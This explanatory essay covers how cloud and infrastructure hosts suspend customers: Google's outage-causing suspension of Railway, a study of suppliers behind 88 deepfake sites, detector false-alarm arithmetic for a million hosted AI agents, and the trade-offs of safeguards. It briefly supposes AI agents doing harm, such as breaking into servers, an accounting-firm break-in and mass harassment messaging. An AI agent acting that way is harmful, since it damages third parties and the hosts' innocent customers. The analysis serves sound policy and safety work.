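Railway had more than three million users running around ten million services and databases, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). It was also a large Google customer, spending about $2 million a month according to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again*.

Railway's monitoring raised an alarm at 22:10 UTC on 19 May, and within nine minutes its engineers found that Google had suspended the account. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), which gives Railway's side, Google suspended the account incorrectly, in an automated action that affected many of Google's customers. Google restored access at 22:29, but the outage lasted about eight hours because lifting the suspension did not restart anything. The last disks came back at 23:54 and the network at about 01:30, and Railway then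 had to restart its own systems step by step.

Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) appeared. TechRadar reports, without naming a source, that Google had detected a surge of abuse, mainly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts and warned the affected users. Railway says nobody contacted customers beforehand. It is unclear whether anyone was mining cryptocurrency on Railway.

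In 2018, Google had promised to be more careful about suspensions after a suspended customer complained of having only three business days to fix the problem before Google deleted its project. 9to5Google reports that Google ended automatic fraud suspensions for established customers who paid offline, such as by invoice, and delayed them for established customers who paid online. For everyone else, it added a second human review. The promise was about fraud, so it may not have covered a sweep against mining.

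Afterwards, Railway began spreading its databases across AWS and its own machines, and it plans to keep Google only as a backup. Google does not appear to have announced any change to how it suspends accounts.

### Why Railway's customers went offline too

Railway is a single customer in Google's records, so Google can see that one of Railway's virtual machines is behaving strangely, but only Railway knows which of its own customers is using it. Suspending Railway's account stops every program in it. If 100 of Railway's three million users had been mining cryptocurrency, the suspension would have cut off 30,000 users for each miner.

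The outage also reached applications hosted on AWS and Railway's own servers, although both kept working. Railway's network relied on a system on Google Cloud to find each application. The network had a saved copy of the locations, but it began to expire at 22:35. After that, visitors got error messages even though the applications were still running. Customers could not retrieve their backups either, because this required Railway's dashboard or API, and both were down. One customer told InfoQ about an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

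A company that sells managed agents on rented machines could lose all of them the same way. If a cloud provider suspects one agent, it can isolate that agent's machine and ask the reseller to identify the customer. This would interrupt only the customers on that machine. A dishonest reseller could exploit this restraint. Virtualine, for example, offered to move its customers' servers out of reach of the police. Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing cut off all of McColo at once, but they had months of evidence against the company as a whole.

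### The companies behind 88 deepfake sites

Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale published *The Backbone of Abuse* on 30 September 2026 in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*. Cole (2026) reports in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* that they searched for deepfake sites between 5 February and 19 March, using keywords and Google's alert service. Of 400 web addresses, 88 led to separate sites with AI-made sexual images of people who had not consented, 38 of them dedicated to such images. The researchers then used public web-analysis tools to identify the companies that served each site.

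Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) gives the counts for the 38 dedicated sites. Most of the totals are numbers of company identifications rather than sites, because the tools could identify several companies for one site, or none.

| Service | Leading company | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Cloudflare | 33 of 43 identifications |
| Content delivery | Cloudflare | 34 of 54 identifications |
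| Domain name system, which directs a web address to a site | Cloudflare | 34 of 39 identifications |
| Security certificates | Google | 31 of 38 sites |
| Advertising | Google | 20 of 40 identifications |
| Site-building software | WordPress | 24 of 27 identifications |
| Domain registration | Namecheap | 13 of 38 sites |
| Email | Proton Mail | 6 of 19 identifications |

According to Cole, all of these companies forbid customers to use their services for illegal activity. Publishing such images is a federal crime in the United States.

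The first row probably overstates Cloudflare's role as a host. Its content delivery network hides the address of a site's server, so a tool that looks up the visible address may name Cloudflare as the host when another company stores the files. Cloudflare could stop relaying such a site but could not delete it.

The sample is mostly celebrities, because the researchers had to recognise people to judge whether the images were fake. Sites that target private individuals may use other suppliers. The study also does not show whether anyone had reported these sites to the companies, so it is stronger evidence that the companies could have acted than that they refused to.

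Google replied that it could not investigate without a list of the domains, and that it blocks advertising on such sites or suspends the advertising accounts. The request for a list was reasonable, since reports without supporting detail achieved little in the malware experiments. But Google could have repeated the researchers' search, because they had found the sites largely through Google's services. When they looked up the 38 dedicated sites by name or address, 34 appeared in the first two pages of Google's results.

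WordPress said that it is open-source software and does not host these sites. That is a good answer for WordPress.org, which distributes the software and cannot switch off a copy on someone else's server, but Farid pointed out that WordPress.com, a separate service, does host websites. Cloudflare, Proton and Namecheap did not respond to Cole's questions.

Cloudflare's transparency report for the first half of 2025 lists 1,475 terminations involving child sexual abuse material and no voluntary domain terminations. So the company does cut off customers over images, but apparently not often on its own initiative. The blocklist operator Spamhaus had already urged Cloudflare in *Too big to care* (2024) to review its abuse policies because criminals were hiding behind its services.

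An earlier review, Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, also found that such sites depend on a few suppliers. It examined 85 websites that sell fake nude pictures made from ordinary photographs. Amazon or Cloudflare provided services to 62 of them, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

One supplier's decision can be enough to close a large site. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reports that MrDeepFakes, a major marketplace for deepfakes, shut down in May 2025 after a critical service provider dropped it. But closing one site may push its users to another. MrDeepFakes itself had grown after Reddit banned its own deepfake forum, according to research cited in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026).

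### A 99% accurate detector and a million agents

To avoid such inaction with AI agents, a host might scan all its customers with an automatic detector. Suppose it hosts a million agents, one in a thousand of which is harmful, and the detector classifies both harmful and harmless agents correctly 99% of the time.

| | Harmful agents | Harmless agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
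| Not flagged | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector finds nearly all the harmful agents, but it also flags 9,990 innocent customers. Only 9% of its alarms are correct, because harmless agents outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1 and even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces many false alarms. To reduce false alarms to about the number of correct ones, the host would need a detector that wrongly flags only one harmless agent in a thousand.

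Repeated scans increase the chance that a harmless agent is flagged at least once. If the detector ran every day and its mistakes were independent, that chance would be 26% over 30 days. In practice, the detector would probably keep wrongly flagging the same unusual customers, such as security testers.

A second detector that was also right 99% of the time would leave about 980 harmful agents and 100 harmless ones on the list, if its errors were independent of the first's. But two detectors that examine the same traffic would probably share many errors. A complaint from a victim is better confirmation because it comes from outside the host's data.

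Whether a host should act on the first alarm depends on how much harm the agents could do. Suspending everyone on the list would cut off about ten innocent customers for each harmful agent, so it does more good than harm only if the average harmful agent would cause more than ten times the damage of a wrongful suspension. If a shop loses $500 during a suspension, the break-even point is about $5,000. The break-in at the accounting firm would easily exceed that, but a few hundred unwanted emails would not. Even above that point, the innocent customers would have reason to object, since they would be harmed to protect other people.

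### Safeguards and the time they take

Some ways of protecting innocent customers also give a harmful agent more time. Others cause little or no delay but have other drawbacks.

| Safeguard | Delay before the host acts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a mild measure | Almost none, if software applies it | The agent may do harm by a route that stays open |
| Warn the customer and wait | Often 24 hours | An attack can continue |
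| Restrict first and explain at once | None | Innocent customers still lose service |
| Have a person check first | About 20 minutes, plus the queue | Staff costs |
| Allow an appeal afterwards | None | The mistake lasts until someone decides |
| Publish counts of suspensions and reversals | None | Nobody gets service back sooner |

In November 2026, Google responded to a developer's widely shared complaint about losing a Google account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the developer had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. Google said that its systems against account hijacking had made a mistake and that the ban had nothing to do with AI use. If someone misuses Antigravity or the company's Gemini models, Google says it disables only that service, and only after a warning.

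A host could similarly block an agent's connection to one victim before isolating the server. This would work for an agent that bothers a single website, but in July OpenAI's agents had several other routes. Quarantine, as in the Mirai trial, is a stronger measure that still gives the owner access to make repairs.

A host can act quickly and still notify the customer. EU law lets a host restrict a service first, as long as it gives reasons by the day the restriction takes effect. Google fell well short of that with SSLMate, a much smaller customer. *Google Suspended SSLMate's Cloud Account Again* reports that the company received no notice of the initial suspension and never learned the reason for it.

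If human reviewers spent 20 minutes on each of the 10,980 alarms in the example, the work would take 3,660 hours, or about 23 working days for a team of 20. At $30 an hour, it would cost about $110,000, or 11 cents for each of the million agents. That cost is manageable, but an agent near the end of the queue would keep running for weeks.

The host could therefore have people check before it acts only when a mistake would affect many others. A 20-minute check before Google suspended Railway might have spared three million users an eight-hour outage. The host could isolate a single small server at once and have someone check it within the hour. Unfortunately, large customers would then get the most careful treatment, even when a small business depends just as heavily on its one server.

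Appeals already tend to favour large customers, and a customer who pays four euros a month has no account manager to contact. Railway filed an urgent ticket, contacted its account manager at Google and had access again seven minutes later. SSLMate waited 12 hours for emails saying Google had reinstated its projects, and another seven hours before it could use its account.

Google also plans to let more people recover suspended accounts by text message. This works for suspected hijackings because the owner can prove who they are, but it would not settle whether an agent is harmful, since a criminal could also pass the check. To decide an appeal about an agent, someone needs to compare the complaint with the agent's logs.

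Outsiders could judge both kinds of error if hosts published the number of complaints they received, how long they took to act, how many suspensions they made and how many they reversed. Cloudflare publishes how many sites it terminated but not how many harmful ones it left online. Google has not published how many accounts it suspended on 19 May or how many of those suspensions were wrongful. Reversals are an imperfect measure, because some wrongly suspended customers will leave without appealing, and a host could improve its figures by rejecting appeals.

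### Should infrastructure companies judge their customers?

The civil-liberties objection is that companies that run servers and networks should not decide who may use them. A forum's moderators can delete one post, but its infrastructure provider can often only remove the whole forum, including the lawful parts. The provider decides without a judge, and the customer may never see the evidence. If a few companies serve most of the internet, a customer they all reject may have no other provider. Once a company has removed one unpopular site, governments and campaigners will ask it to remove others, including sites that publish things a government wants to suppress.

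On this view, prosecutors should persuade a court first, and they have begun to do so with deepfakes. In June 2026, the US government used warrants to seize two domains under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the first federal law against publishing such images, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). In September, Manhattan's district attorney seized 12 more sites, which had videos of about 1,200 people, according to Bradbury's *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA* (2026).

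Private enforcement can also fail. Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, in September 2022 after a public campaign. Yen (2025) points out in *Cutting a Hydra's Head* that when Cloudflare's network failed for several hours in November 2025, X and ChatGPT had trouble but Kiwi Farms stayed online because it no longer depended on Cloudflare.

But a removal can do some good even if the site survives. *Bad Gateway*, by ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, found that extremist websites could lose popularity immediately after a supplier dropped them, and that some never regained it. They also paid more to replace the lost services. For someone shown in a site's fake images, a smaller audience is an improvement.

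The other reply is that a company that keeps serving a harmful site has also made a decision, and that decision harms the people in the images. The two actions by prosecutors covered 14 sites, while three researchers found 88 in six weeks. Courts can examine evidence better than an abuse desk, but they could not review every abuse report before a host acts, since a single host may receive more than a million over several years.

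The objection is weaker when an agent is breaking into a server. The host can judge the attack from connection logs without considering anyone's opinions, and it can restore the service within hours if it was wrong. That is a much smaller power than banning a customer for what they publish. The host should still suspend only the attacking server, since the same customer may run a newspaper on another one.

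An agent that sends messages is harder to judge. A political campaign and a harassment campaign could both use agents to write to thousands of strangers, and the traffic might look the same. To tell them apart, the host would have to read the messages and decide which were acceptable. Unless the messages contain a clear threat or obvious fraud, a court is better suited to make that decision, even though the agent may send many more before the court rules.
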